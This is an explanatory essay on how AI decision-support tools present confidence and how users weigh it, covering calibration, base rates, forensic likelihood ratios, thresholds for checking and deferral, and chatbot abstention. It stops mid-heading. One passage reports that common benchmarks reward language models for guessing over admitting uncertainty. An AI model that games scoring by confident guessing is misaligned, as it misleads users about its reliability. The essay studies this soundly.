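# AI output as evidence: how tools show confidence and what users do with it

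## What it means to treat an AI's output as evidence

Hospitals, banks and child welfare services use AI systems that assess an X-ray, a card payment or a report of neglect and leave the decision to a radiologist, a fraud analyst or a social worker. Researchers call these systems decision-support tools, but disagree about whether they should show the person a conclusion or material the person can use to reach one.

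Suppose a radiologist is reading a chest scan with software that shows only the word "cancer" beside the image. The radiologist can agree or disagree, but can't tell whether the model scored cancer at 55% or at 99%. Another version of the software, which can use the same model, shows a probability of 90%, an outline around one region of the lung, and two similar past scans with the diagnosis each patient turned out to have. The radiologist can then study the outlined region, decide whether the past cases really resemble this one, and consider whether anything in the patient's history suggests a different conclusion.

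The single word is an example of *oracle presentation*, in which the user sees the output as an answer to accept or reject, with no usable sign of its uncertainty. In *evidence presentation*, the user sees it as one uncertain input to weigh with other information. Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) draw this contrast in similar words in *From Oracular to Judicial*. Their "judicial" design shows a clinician contrasting explanations, and the clinician makes the final decision. In their test, it helped experienced users with complex cases but helped inexperienced users less, perhaps because the extra material takes effort to absorb.

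A more radical design gives no recommendation. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) calls this evaluative AI. The user picks a hypothesis, the tool returns the evidence for and against it, and the user chooses what to examine next. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version and found that people made more accurate decisions with it than with recommendations. People also relied on the tool less, but rejected slightly more of its correct output. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, want to give the idea a formal basis in computational argumentation, which evaluates competing claims using the arguments for and against them.

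*Confidence* is the probability a system assigns to its output being correct. Dorsch and Moll (2024) argue in *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* that a tool should report confidence alongside reasons and counterfactuals, which are changes to the case that would have altered the output.

The usefulness of a confidence figure depends on two properties that are easy to confuse, calibration and discrimination. A tool is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is correct. For example, of all the scans it marks as 90% likely to be cancer, 90% are cancer. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates correct outputs from wrong ones. A tool can have either property without the other. If half the patients in a sample have cancer, a tool that gives every patient a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify who has it. A tool that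 gives 60% to every patient with cancer and 55% to every patient without it separates the two groups perfectly but is poorly calibrated, because the actual cancer rates at those figures are 100% and 0%.

*Overreliance* means accepting AI output that is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting AI output that is right. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish both from trust, which is an attitude, whereas reliance is behaviour that an observer can check case by case. They also warn against treating agreement as success, since a user who accepts everything from an accurate tool will mostly be right without showing that they can tell its good advice from its bad. Overreliance can come from *automation bias*, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary information. The opposite tendency, discounting advice because a machine produced it,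 is called *algorithm aversion*.

### What 90% is worth in a different clinic

When a tool reports a 90% chance of cancer, that figure describes the patients on whom its developers tested it. Suppose they used a collection of scans in which half showed cancer, and the figure is calibrated for that collection. The *base rate* is how common a condition is among the cases at hand, before considering evidence about any single case. It is 50% in this collection but may be 1% in a screening clinic. The radiologist there needs a way to adjust the figure by replacing the collection's base rate with the clinic's.

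Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, does this most simply with odds. Odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, so 50% is 1 to 1 and 90% is 9 to 1. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In the developers' collection, the score raised the odds from 1:1 to 9:1, so its likelihood ratio is 9. This ratio is the part of the output that still applies at another clinic.

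| Probability before the scan | Odds | Odds × 9 | Probability after the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (developers' collection) | 1 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 30% (an expert's view of a referred patient) | 3 to 7 | 27 to 7 | 79% |
| 1% (screening clinic) | 1 to 99 | 9 to 99 | 8% |

Counting patients gives the same answer. Suppose the score turns up in 9% of people with cancer and 1% of people without. Among 10,000 people at the screening clinic, 100 have cancer, and 9 of them get the score. Of the other 9,900, 99 get it too. So of the 108 people with the score, 9 have cancer, or about 8%. A radiologist who reads the 90% as the patient's chance of having cancer overestimates it by a factor of more than ten, even though the tool performs exactly as its developers measured.

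The middle row shows a patient whose symptoms and history would have led the expert to estimate a 30% chance of cancer before looking at the scan. The same score raises that chance to 79%.

This reasoning depends on several assumptions. The 90% must be calibrated on the developers' collection and not already adjusted for the new clinic, or the correction will be applied twice. Scans of cancer must look the same in both places, as must scans of healthy lungs, with only the proportions changing. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, state this condition for medical images and tie it to problems where the disease causes the appearance of the image. The condition can fail if the new clinic uses a different scanner or sees cancers at an earlier stage. Finally, the expert's 30% must come from something other than the scan.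 It already includes the base rate, so the 1% should not be counted again.

Godau and colleagues simulated such shifts on 30 medical imaging tasks. Calibration error grew as the mix of cases moved away from the mix in development. The area under the ROC curve, a common measure of discrimination, does not depend on the mix, so a hospital can buy a tool with an excellent, accurately measured discrimination score and still misread its probabilities. Recalibrating the tool requires only an estimate of the local base rate. Yet among 53 published works that used the same data, Godau and colleagues found only one that explicitly mentioned recalibration. *Shift Happens* (2021) gives an example from outside medicine, a new payment card with too few frauds to train a new model but perhaps enough to estimate how common fraud is and adjust the old model's output accordingly.

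### Counting one fact twice

The 79% depends on the expert having information that the model did not. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from chest X-rays. An opacity on the image could be fluid, pus or blood. Pus from pneumonia is the usual explanation, but if the patient has no persistent cough, cancer becomes more likely. The model in the study receives only the image, so a radiologist who has read the clinical history has information that the model lacks.

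Suppose a later tool also takes the referral note as input. The image has a likelihood ratio of 3, and a fact in the note independently has another 3, which together make the 9 behind the tool's 90%. The expert started at odds of 1 to 7, read the same note, and moved to 3 to 7, which is the 30% in the table. Only the image adds new information for this expert, so the correct odds are 3 to 7 multiplied by 3, or 9 to 7, a probability of 56%. An expert who multiplies by the full 9 counts the note twice and gets 79% again. The expert can't tell which calculation is right unless the tool lists its inputs.

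*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) measures overlap as the share of the AI's cues that the human already has. This overlap matters a great deal for rare conditions. In the paper's example, a disease affects 0.1% of people, and the doctor and the AI each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, and two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. But if both flags rest entirely on the same feature of the same X-ray, the second adds nothing and the probability stays at 6.5%. A doctor who wrongly treats those flags as independent will put it at 83.1%.

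An extra signal can never make decisions worse on average for an ideal Bayesian reasoner, who allows for overlap between signals. Amin and colleagues show that this guarantee fails for people who treat overlapping signals as independent. These people gain the value of the tool's new information minus the loss from misusing the tool, and the loss can be larger. When overlap is low, the tool still helps them. At intermediate overlap, a weak AI does harm and only a strong one helps. At high overlap, assistance is never the best arrangement, and either the person or the AI should decide alone. The model is simple and assumes that users make only this mistake, so its boundaries between these cases are better read as showing what can go wrong than as predictions for any particular clinic.

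Radiologists do seem to make the mistake. Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 of them, showed them AI probabilities for some cases, and fitted their estimates to an equation:

log odds after seeing the AI = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's output) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own information)

An ideal reasoner has b and d both equal to 1, and works out the AI's likelihood ratio given what they already know. The paper formalizes automation bias as b being larger than d, which means the person overweights the AI relative to their own information. Automation neglect is the reverse. The model that best fit the radiologists' behaviour combined automation neglect with a failure to allow for information they shared with the AI. A second experiment, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), also found automation neglect.

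These two errors can cancel out. In the example of the shared note, an expert who halves the weight on the tool (b = 0.5) reduces the factor of 9 to 3 and gets the correct answer, 56%, by luck. If the tool had seen only the scan, the same habit would still give 56%, but the correct answer would be 79%.

### Why forensic experts stop short of the conclusion

Forensic science has rules for how experts report evidence to the people who decide a case. *Forensic science activities* (2026), the Forensic Science Regulator's guidance for England and Wales, has the expert compare two rival propositions, typically the prosecution's and the defence's, and report a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the findings would be under one proposition than under the other. Under the guidance, the judge or jury decides which proposition is more likely to be true, because that depends on all the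 evidence in the case. NIST, the US standards institute, quotes a European guideline to the same effect.

Suppose a trace is 1,000 times more probable if the suspect left it than if a stranger did. If 10,000 people could have left it and nothing else singles out the suspect, the odds that the suspect left it start at 1 to 9,999, and the trace raises them to about 1 to 10, a probability of 9%. Concluding that the odds are 1,000 to 1 is the error that the guidance calls the transposed conditional, or prosecutor's fallacy. The radiologist in a screening clinic who takes the 90% on the screen at face value makes a similar error.

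The division of labour also helps prevent double counting. Under the guidance, experts should not see facts that are irrelevant to their task, such as previous convictions. If a conviction influenced an examiner's opinion and the jury also heard about it, the jury would count it twice.

How far the court should adopt the expert's number is disputed. Gittelson (2018) reports Lund and Iyer's objection that a decision maker should not accept an expert's likelihood ratio without further consideration, and rejects it as a misunderstanding of the method. The regulator limits how precisely experts can state the ratio. They report a ratio of 10 or more to two significant figures when the data are good, and only to an order of magnitude when the data are limited. When a ratio rests on personal experience alone, the expert must express it in words and make clear that others with different experience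 might disagree.

The probability an AI tool displays already includes a base rate, and users can remove its effect only if they know what that rate is.

### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

The discussion so far has assumed that users should weigh an AI's output against their other reasons. Some philosophers deny this for cases where one party is plainly the better judge. Joseph Raz developed this view for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski adapted it to belief. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey 2018) quotes her claim that an authority's word gives "a reason that replaces other reasons the subject has". For example, a driver who is late but stops at a red light because the law requires it still has a reason to hurry, but does not weigh that reason against the law. The authority does not have to be a person. *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's book in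 Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reports that an object or even a strategy can serve as an authority, which leaves room for an AI tool.

A numerical example illustrates Raz's argument, usually known as the track-record argument. Suppose a radiologist answers a yes-or-no question correctly on 70 scans in 100, a model does so on 90, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 34 scans, and the model will be right on 27 of those. If the radiologist always goes with the model, the score is 90. If the radiologist gives the model's opinion extra credit but still sides with their own view in half the disagreements, with no special insight into which half, the score drops to 80. Each override replaces a 79% chance of being right with a 21% chance, so a weaker judge who weighs a stronger one's opinion this way only adds error. Amin and colleagues note real settings in which AI alone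 has outperformed people working with it.

Zagzebski also compares people with rats. When a light flashes green 75% of the time, rats always bet on green and are right 75% of the time. People bet on green about three times in four, hoping to catch the reds, which would make them right 62.5% of the time on average. The judgment people use to weigh evidence may also be faulty. Lackey, a critic of Zagzebski's view, concedes that this point has force, and gives the example of someone who is bad at recognising sexism and has a colleague who is good at it. If that person weighs the colleague's word against their own impressions, their bias affects the conclusion again.

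But Raz's argument assumes that there is "no other relevant information available", and Lackey's strongest reply challenges that assumption. Following the authority except when one knows it is wrong is a better policy than always following it. If the radiologist overrides the model on only four scans, each time because of a fact the model never had, and is right on three of them, the score rises to 92. To spot those four scans, the radiologist has to keep considering their own evidence, which replacement rules out.

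Lackey also points out that an authority's good record does not require its word to replace one's own reasons. Someone could follow the authority every time and still be weighing its word, provided that word is strong enough evidence. Bayes' rule supports this. On an even mix of cases, the model's "yes" multiplies the odds of cancer by 9 and the radiologist's "no" multiplies them by 3/7, which gives odds of 27 to 7, or a 79% chance of cancer. If missed cancers and false alarms are treated as equally bad, a radiologist who weighs correctly sides with the model in every bare disagreement and departs from it only when other evidence is strong enough to cancel the factor of 9. The fall to 80 came from weighing badly, so it doesn't count against the theory of weighing, though this is less reassuring to anyone who doubts that people can weigh well.

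Another problem is what to do when an authority makes an outrageous claim. Zagzebski allows that a physician who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour may lose the standing of an authority. Lackey answers that the patient can recognize the prescription as absurd only by using other things they know, which they were supposed to have set aside. Lackey would have us treat experts as advisers, as jurors do when they hear experts from both sides, and argues that jurors would be largely unnecessary if experts were authorities. Lackey later extended the criticism to modified versions of the replacement view in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*.

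Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that users should add an AI's output to their other evidence rather than let it replace their own reasoning. Lange thinks the objections to replacement are stronger for AI than for human authorities. A strong record makes a tool look infallible, so users assume that it has already considered whatever they know. The tool also shows none of the hesitation or incoherence that can reveal a bad human authority. And a doctor who gives up their own reasoning for a bare verdict gets no reasons in return. The last two objections apply mainly to oracle presentation, because a calibrated confidence figure expresses a kind of hesitation and an outlined region gives the user at least the start of a reason.

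Lange's own rule is closer to replacement than its "total evidence" label suggests. The user defers to the tool except in four situations: the question lies outside the tool's validated domain, there are signs of bias or recurring error, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has independent reasons that the tool plausibly did not consider. In practice this is Lackey's policy of following the authority with exceptions, and it is less work for a busy clinic than a fresh calculation for every scan. The last exception is the hardest to use, because a radiologist needs some idea of what the tool took into account, and the word "cancer" on a screen doesn't provide one.

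## When to proceed and when to check

A radiologist who estimates that a patient has an 8% chance of cancer still has to decide what to do. That chance might justify another scan, but not removing part of a lung. To decide, the radiologist needs a *threshold*, the probability at which the best action changes, which depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### Acting on a probability

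Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. Let p be the probability that the patient has it. Let B be the benefit of treating someone who is ill, compared with leaving them untreated, and let H be the harm of treating someone who is well. Treatment brings the benefit with probability p and the harm with probability 1 − p, so on average it is worth giving when

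p × B > (1 − p) × H

which rearranges to

p > H / (H + B)

If the benefit of treatment is nine times the harm, the threshold for treating is a 10% chance of disease. *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) gives the same example and writes the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit and H the harm, so only their ratio matters. A doctor can set that ratio by judging how many healthy people it would be acceptable to treat in order to treat one sick person, without putting a separate value on a life or a side effect. A patient with an 8% chance of disease falls just short of the threshold at nine to one, but should be treated at nineteen to one, where the threshold is 5%.

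*Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* traces this threshold to work by Pauker and Kassirer in 1975. The threshold applies when no further test is available. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), they added the option of testing first, which splits the threshold in two. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between them, the doctor should test and follow the result.

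Both can be worked out with the odds form of Bayes' rule. Suppose a test is positive in 90% of people with the disease and in 10% of people without it. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 9, and a negative result divides them by 9. The treatment threshold of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. A positive result can raise a patient to that level only if they start at odds of at least 1 to 81, or 1.2%. A negative result can lower a patient to it only if they start at even odds, or 50%, at most. So the test can change what the doctor does only if the patient's probability of disease starts between 1.2% and 50%.

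De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, give the general formulas, in which Se is the share of sick people who test positive and Sp is the share of healthy people who test negative:

testing threshold = (1 − Sp) × H / [(1 − Sp) × H + Se × B]

test-treatment threshold = Sp × H / [Sp × H + (1 − Se) × B]

These formulas assume the test is free and harmless. If its expense and harm together equal a tenth of H, the useful range in the example shrinks to between 2.4% and 44%. A doctor can use the same calculation to decide whether an AI tool is worth consulting. If a patient's probability of disease is already 79%, a negative output from a tool as accurate as this test would lower it to about 29%, which is still well above the 10% needed to treat, so the output would not change the decision.

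Doctors' decisions move in the direction the formula predicts. Djulbegovic and colleagues gave 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, written cases of pulmonary embolism and leukaemia, and fewer chose treatment as its benefits shrank relative to its harms. But the thresholds doctors report can be far from the calculated ones. For tuberculosis of the lungs, de Rooij and colleagues calculated thresholds of around 2–3%, while doctors gave intuitive thresholds of 20–50%. Regret may explain part of the gap, since doctors seem to give more weight to a death caused by unnecessary treatment than to one caused by untreated disease. In a Rwandan study, including regret and cost raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, but doctors' intuitive threshold was 52.5%. Whether the extra weight on regret is a mistake or a reasonable value can't be determined by calculation.

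### Checking an output before using it

Users of AI tools must often choose whether to use an output as it stands or check it first. Suppose an accountant receives figures that an AI tool has extracted from invoices. Let p be the tool's confidence in a figure, and assume it is calibrated. A missed error takes L minutes to fix later. A check takes c minutes and catches a share d of the errors.

Using a figure unchecked costs (1 − p) × L on average. Checking it costs c, plus the cost of any error that the check misses, which averages (1 − d) × (1 − p) × L. The check therefore saves d × (1 − p) × L, and the accountant should skip it when that saving is less than c, which means when

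p > 1 − c / (d × L)

If a check takes two minutes and catches 80% of errors, and an error would waste 200 minutes, checking saves time on average when confidence is below 1 − 2/160, or 98.75%. If an error would waste only 20 minutes, that threshold falls to 1 − 2/16, or 87.5%. A user should therefore check a figure at 95% confidence in the 200-minute case but not in the 20-minute case.

| Cost of an error (minutes) | Skip the check above this confidence, if checks catch 80% of errors | The same, if checks catch 20% |
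|---|---|---|
| 2 | never worth checking | never worth checking |
| 20 | 87.5% | 50% |
| 200 | 98.75% | 95% |
| 2,000 | 99.875% | 99.5% |

A poor checker has lower thresholds, so checking is worthwhile for fewer outputs. Suppose 30 of 1,000 figures at 97% confidence are wrong, and each uncaught error wastes 200 minutes. A good checker spends 2,000 minutes, finds 24 errors and saves 4,800 minutes. A poor checker would find only 6 errors in the same time and save 1,200 minutes, which is less than the checking takes. It therefore makes sense for the poor checker not to check, and all 30 errors go through. A manager who sees staff accepting most outputs unchecked can't tell from this whether the tool is good or the staff are poor at checking.

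Measurements of AI reviewers suggest how much d can vary. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker found 60% of 90 inserted mistakes, including 67% of those in mathematics and 54% of those in cross-references. People checked the possible mistakes it flagged in published papers and confirmed 83%.

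The other 17% were false alarms, which the formula above leaves out. If a checker wrongly "corrects" a share f of correct outputs, and each new error also costs L, the threshold becomes (d − c/L) / (d + f). Spoiling one correct output in a hundred lowers the threshold from 98.75% to about 97.5%.

The time lost to a check also depends on what else the checker has to do. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team with a queue of work, in which time spent on one output delays everything behind it. As the queue grows, each check causes more delay, and reviewers rationally check less. If congestion doubles the time lost to the accountant's check from two minutes to four, the threshold falls from 98.75% to 97.5%, even though an error would have the same consequences.

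An employee and an employer may also disagree about L. If an error loses the accountant 20 minutes to rework but loses the firm the equivalent of 200, the accountant will skip checks above 87.5%, while the firm would want them up to 98.75%. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that such a mismatch can make AI lower the quality of someone's work even if that person is unbiased and judges the AI correctly. Workers who are bad at finding errors are the most at risk. A small difference in this skill can also determine whether a worker delegates the whole task or does it by hand, because behaviour changes abruptly at a threshold.

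Faster checks have the opposite effect to congestion. If the tool links each figure to its place on the invoice, a two-minute check might take 30 seconds. For an error that would take up 20 minutes, the threshold for proceeding without a check then rises from 87.5% to 96.9%, so more outputs get checked and fewer errors survive, even if the model is no more accurate. *The Checking Problem* (2026) applies similar reasoning to whole tools. It argues that they are worth using even when every output is reviewed if checking takes much less work than producing the output, as when extracting fields from documents, but not if checking takes almost as much work as making the decision.

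The accountant could also vary how long each check takes. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checks in which a longer look finds more errors, but with diminishing returns. In its example, finding an error that is present takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10 minutes, and an error that escapes causes 600 minutes of damage. Checking is worthwhile only when the AI's error rate is above about 0.85%. Above that rate, a worker who knows the error rate checks just long enough to bring the rate of escaped errors down to 0.85%, whatever the AI's original rate. A better AI therefore makes the work faster but no more accurate, until it becomes good enough to use without checking. This exact result depends on simplifying assumptions, including at most one important error per draft.

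### Leaving the case to a person

A tool can also withhold its answer when its confidence is low. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow derived the best rule for this in pattern recognition. If an error carries a loss of 1 and withholding an answer carries a loss of c, the system should answer only when the probability of its best answer is above 1 − c. This is the checking rule with L set to 1 and a checker who catches everything. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), c is 0.2, so the system answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 80%, answers "no" when it is below 20%, and withholds an answer in between.

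*Sem-Detect* (2026) shows the trade-off in a system that classifies peer reviews as written by a human, written by AI or refined by AI. With a cut-off of 80% confidence, the system classifies 79% of the reviews and gets 94.7% of those right, leaving the other 21% for people. Correct predictions average 91% confidence and wrong ones 72%. The paper cites this gap as evidence that the scores are well calibrated, but it shows only that confidence tends to be higher when the system is right (discrimination), not that confidence matches accuracy (calibration).

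Chow's rule gives every rejected case the same penalty, whoever receives it. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) explains why that can go wrong. Suppose a model is bad at detecting melanomas that lack pigment. If the doctor who would receive these cases is even worse at detecting them, the model should answer despite its low confidence. If the doctor is especially good at diagnosing some other condition, the model should pass on those cases even when it is fairly confident. Madras and colleagues call their alternative *learning to defer*, where deferring means passing a case to a person instead of deciding it. They also apply it to fairness. If a doctor's decisions are biased against one group of patients, a less biased model should pass fewer of that group's cases to the doctor.

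Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state the best rule when all errors are equally bad and the expert's time is free. The system should defer when the probability of its best answer is no higher than the expert's chance of being right on that case. A model at 90% should defer to a doctor who gets such cases right 97% of the time, but not to one who gets 85% right. If consulting the doctor takes time, the doctor's advantage has to be large enough to pay for it:

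defer when p < (expert's chance of being right) − c / L

With c = 2 and L = 200, the model should defer to the better doctor when its confidence is below 96%, and to the worse one when its confidence is below 84%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent condition for deciding which fields in a financial document need human review.

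The hard part is estimating the expert's chance of being right on a particular case, especially since the expert may have information that the model lacks. Mozannar and Sontag's method uses a record of the expert's past decisions to train the model, with "defer" as one of its possible answers. This also lets the model specialize in the cases where the expert needs help. In their illustration, there are two groups of cases. The expert is always right on the larger group, and the model is too simple to fit both. A model trained alone does badly on both groups, while one trained together with the deferral rule leaves the larger group to the expert and learns the smaller one well.

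Much of the early evidence for these methods comes from simulated experts, but real experts get tired, improve and change jobs. Later work includes *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025), on choosing among several experts when consulting them is costly, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), on experts who change over time.

Unlike evidence presentation, deferral assigns each case to either the model or the person. In the setup that Madras and colleagues describe, the person adopts the model's answer whenever it gives one. A radiologist who knows that a patient has no persistent cough therefore cannot combine that fact with a confident output. This saves the radiologist time but loses whatever the radiologist could have added to those cases.

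### Telling a chatbot when to answer

Chatbots face a similar choice between answering and saying "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that common tests teach language models to guess when they should say "I don't know". Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined were graded this way.

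They propose adding an instruction to each question that says to answer only if more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right can expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% case, but its formula gives 3.) This is the doctor's treatment rule again, with a benefit of 1 for a right answer and a harm of t/(1 − t) for a wrong one.

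*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent scale, on which a correct answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, so the expected score for answering is p − t. The paper notes that this gives the model an incentive to abstain at the right point but doesn't ensure that it can estimate its own chance of being right.

A model may also misapply a stated confidence threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested Gemma 27B, an open model from Google. With no stated threshold, Gemma tended to abstain when its confidence was below about 39%. When researchers stated one, Gemma gave too little weight to its own confidence. Raising the threshold by 10 points made Gemma abstain more, and offsetting that effect took about 15 extra points of confidence, when 10 should have been enough.

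Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a mistake causes, but consider this impractical for a general test because the harm varies with the application and the user. Stating the threshold in the prompt at least makes it visible, and lets one model serve users who want different levels of caution. But abstaining withholds information from users who can weigh evidence. A historian with other sources might find a suggested date useful at 60% confidence, provided the chatbot shows the 60%. A chatbot that gives bare answers above 75% and abstains below it is more careful than one that always answers, but it still doesn't show users how confident it is in each answer.

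### When the inputs are wrong

All these rules assume the stated confidence is accurate, but models differ in how accurate it is. Overconfidence can waste more time than underconfidence. Suppose the accountant's tool shows 99% for figures that are right only 95% of the time, and a missed error takes up 200 minutes. The accountant skips the check and loses an average of 10 minutes per figure, 6 more than with checking. If the tool shows 95% when the truth is 99%, the accountant checks unnecessarily and spends an average of 2.4 minutes per figure, 0.4 more than without checking.

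Lijo's model gives the same kind of result. When an AI makes enough errors to need plenty of checking, a worker who believes its error rate is a tenth of the true one loses 33.5 minutes per task, while one who believes it is ten times the true rate loses 7 minutes. The overconfident worker also appears about 12 minutes faster, because the time lost to missed errors comes later and often falls on someone else. Lijo tested the prediction on an AI reviewer checking drafts that each contained nine figures. When told the drafts had a tenth of their real error rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per draft and missed an error in 22.5% of drafts. When told the true rate, it missed none. Because the reviewer was an AI, the experiment is not direct evidence about people.

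Showing that a tool is safe to use unchecked takes a lot of evidence. In Lijo's example, 352 drafts in a row would have to pass a full check to establish with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.85%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* calculates that a limit of 0.1% would need about 2,995 error-free results. Both figures assume independent trials, so a thousand invoices from one supplier, all using the same template, give the accountant much less evidence than a thousand from different suppliers.

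A confidence score also has to describe the thing the user is deciding about. If an invoice has 20 fields, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that the whole invoice is right is about 82%. An accountant deciding whether to pay the invoice needs the 82% figure rather than the 99% for each field.

Costs are often harder to establish than probabilities. According to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), they are usually unknown in practice. A rough estimate is enough for most outputs. If the accountant thinks an error wastes 100 minutes when it wastes 200, the threshold moves from 98.75% to 97.5%, and only the figures between those two values wrongly go unchecked. At 98%, skipping the check loses 4 minutes on average instead of 2.8. Underestimating the cost by a factor of ten does much more damage, because the threshold drops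 to 87.5%.

The checking formula also assumes that the checker catches the same share of errors at every level of confidence. That fails if the same cases are hard for both the AI and the checker. A blurred digit that looks like a clear 8 to the model may look like a clear 8 to the accountant too. Someone who catches 80% of errors overall might catch only 20% of those the model made with high confidence, which would lower the threshold in the range where most decisions fall. A different checker helps only if it misses different errors. The AI reviewers that Litvak tested caught partly different errors, and together they caught 93 of the 100 planted. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from a paper instead of inserting a mistake. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) also assumes that human reviewers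 never make mistakes, so its thresholds will lead to too much checking where reviewers do make them.

The two kinds of error rarely do equal harm. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, give illustrative values for a clinic: 2 for finding a cancer, −10 for missing one, 1 for a correct all-clear and −1 for a false alarm. Finding a cancer is worth 12 more than missing it, and a false alarm is worth 2 less than a correct all-clear, so the clinic should follow up any patient whose chance of cancer is above 2/14, or about 14%. The checking rule also needs a different L for each answer. If L is 200 for a missed cancer and 20 for a false alarm, the same two-minute check is worth doing for an all-clear at 95% confidence but not for a "cancer" result at 95%.

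Lehner and Yeo add that a clinic may suffer more from a cancer missed because of the AI than from one its doctors would have missed anyway, since reviewers may blame the doctor for relying on a machine. In one simulation, the AI decided alone whenever it was confident that cancer was present or absent. This helped patients most when the AI and the doctors tended to make different judgments, which was also when the clinic fared worst. Requiring a doctor's reading for confident all-clears almost eliminated the blame and kept about 85% of the benefit to patients. The simulation uses invented numbers, but it illustrates why a hospital might reasonably require more confidence for all-clears than patient outcomes alone would suggest.

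### A single cut-off, a few tiers or a number

A designer could spare users these calculations by telling everyone to accept outputs above 90%, but that rule suits only some cases. It is close to right for the accountant with a good check when an error wastes 20 minutes. If an error wastes 200 minutes, the rule lets through outputs between 90% and 98.75% that should be checked. If an error wastes 2 minutes, it requires checks that can never save as much time as they take. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* likewise concludes that no universal threshold is generally best, and suggests sorting fields into five classes of severity according to how people will use them. The same date might be moderately important in a search index but legally critical when it sets a filing deadline.

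In medicine, the probability of disease at which doctors start treatment varies even more widely, even within a single disease. De Rooij and colleagues report a study of tuberculosis in patients with HIV that inferred these thresholds from doctors' decisions about hypothetical cases. The threshold was close to 0% for an unstable patient who might have tuberculous meningitis and about 80% for a stable hospital patient who might have tuberculosis elsewhere. A fixed cut-off of 90% would leave both patients untreated at a probability of 85%, which is above both thresholds.

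Many tools, often clinical ones, replace the number with a few *tiers*, which are labelled levels of confidence or severity, each with its own response. Tiers lead to the same decisions as the number if their boundaries match the user's thresholds. Under Chow's rule with a cut-off of 80%, for example, the system answers whether its confidence is 88% or 96%. Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds produce three tiers: leave the patient alone, test, or treat.

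Tiers lose information when the edges fall in the wrong place for a particular user. If "high confidence" means 90% or higher, an accountant who loses 200 minutes to each error can't separate the figures at 92%, which need a check, from those at 99%, which don't. Tiers also make it harder to combine the output with other evidence. Suppose a radiologist has independent information that is 20 times more probable if the patient doesn't have cancer. That information lowers a 90% probability of cancer to 31%, but lowers a 99% probability only to 83%. Because both outputs have the same label, the radiologist can't tell which calculation to make.

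Tiers have some practical advantages over exact numbers. A hospital can agree in advance what staff should do at each level, so that a tired doctor doesn't have to work out a threshold. Tiers are also easier to verify. A hospital may never see enough outputs at exactly 93.7% to know whether that figure is accurate, but it can collect 300 outputs from its top tier and count the mistakes. If it finds none, and the outputs are independent, it can be 95% confident that the tier's error rate is below about 1%. That would justify skipping a two-minute check if an error would waste 200 minutes, but not if it would waste 2,000.

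## Can the confidence figure be believed?

An accountant who skips checks above 87.5% confidence will lose time if answers marked 90% are right only 80% of the time. Image classifiers, such as the chest X-ray model, compute a probability as part of reaching an answer. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, produce text, so a developer has to choose a method for getting a confidence figure from them, and different methods can give very different figures for the same answer.

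### Where the figure comes from

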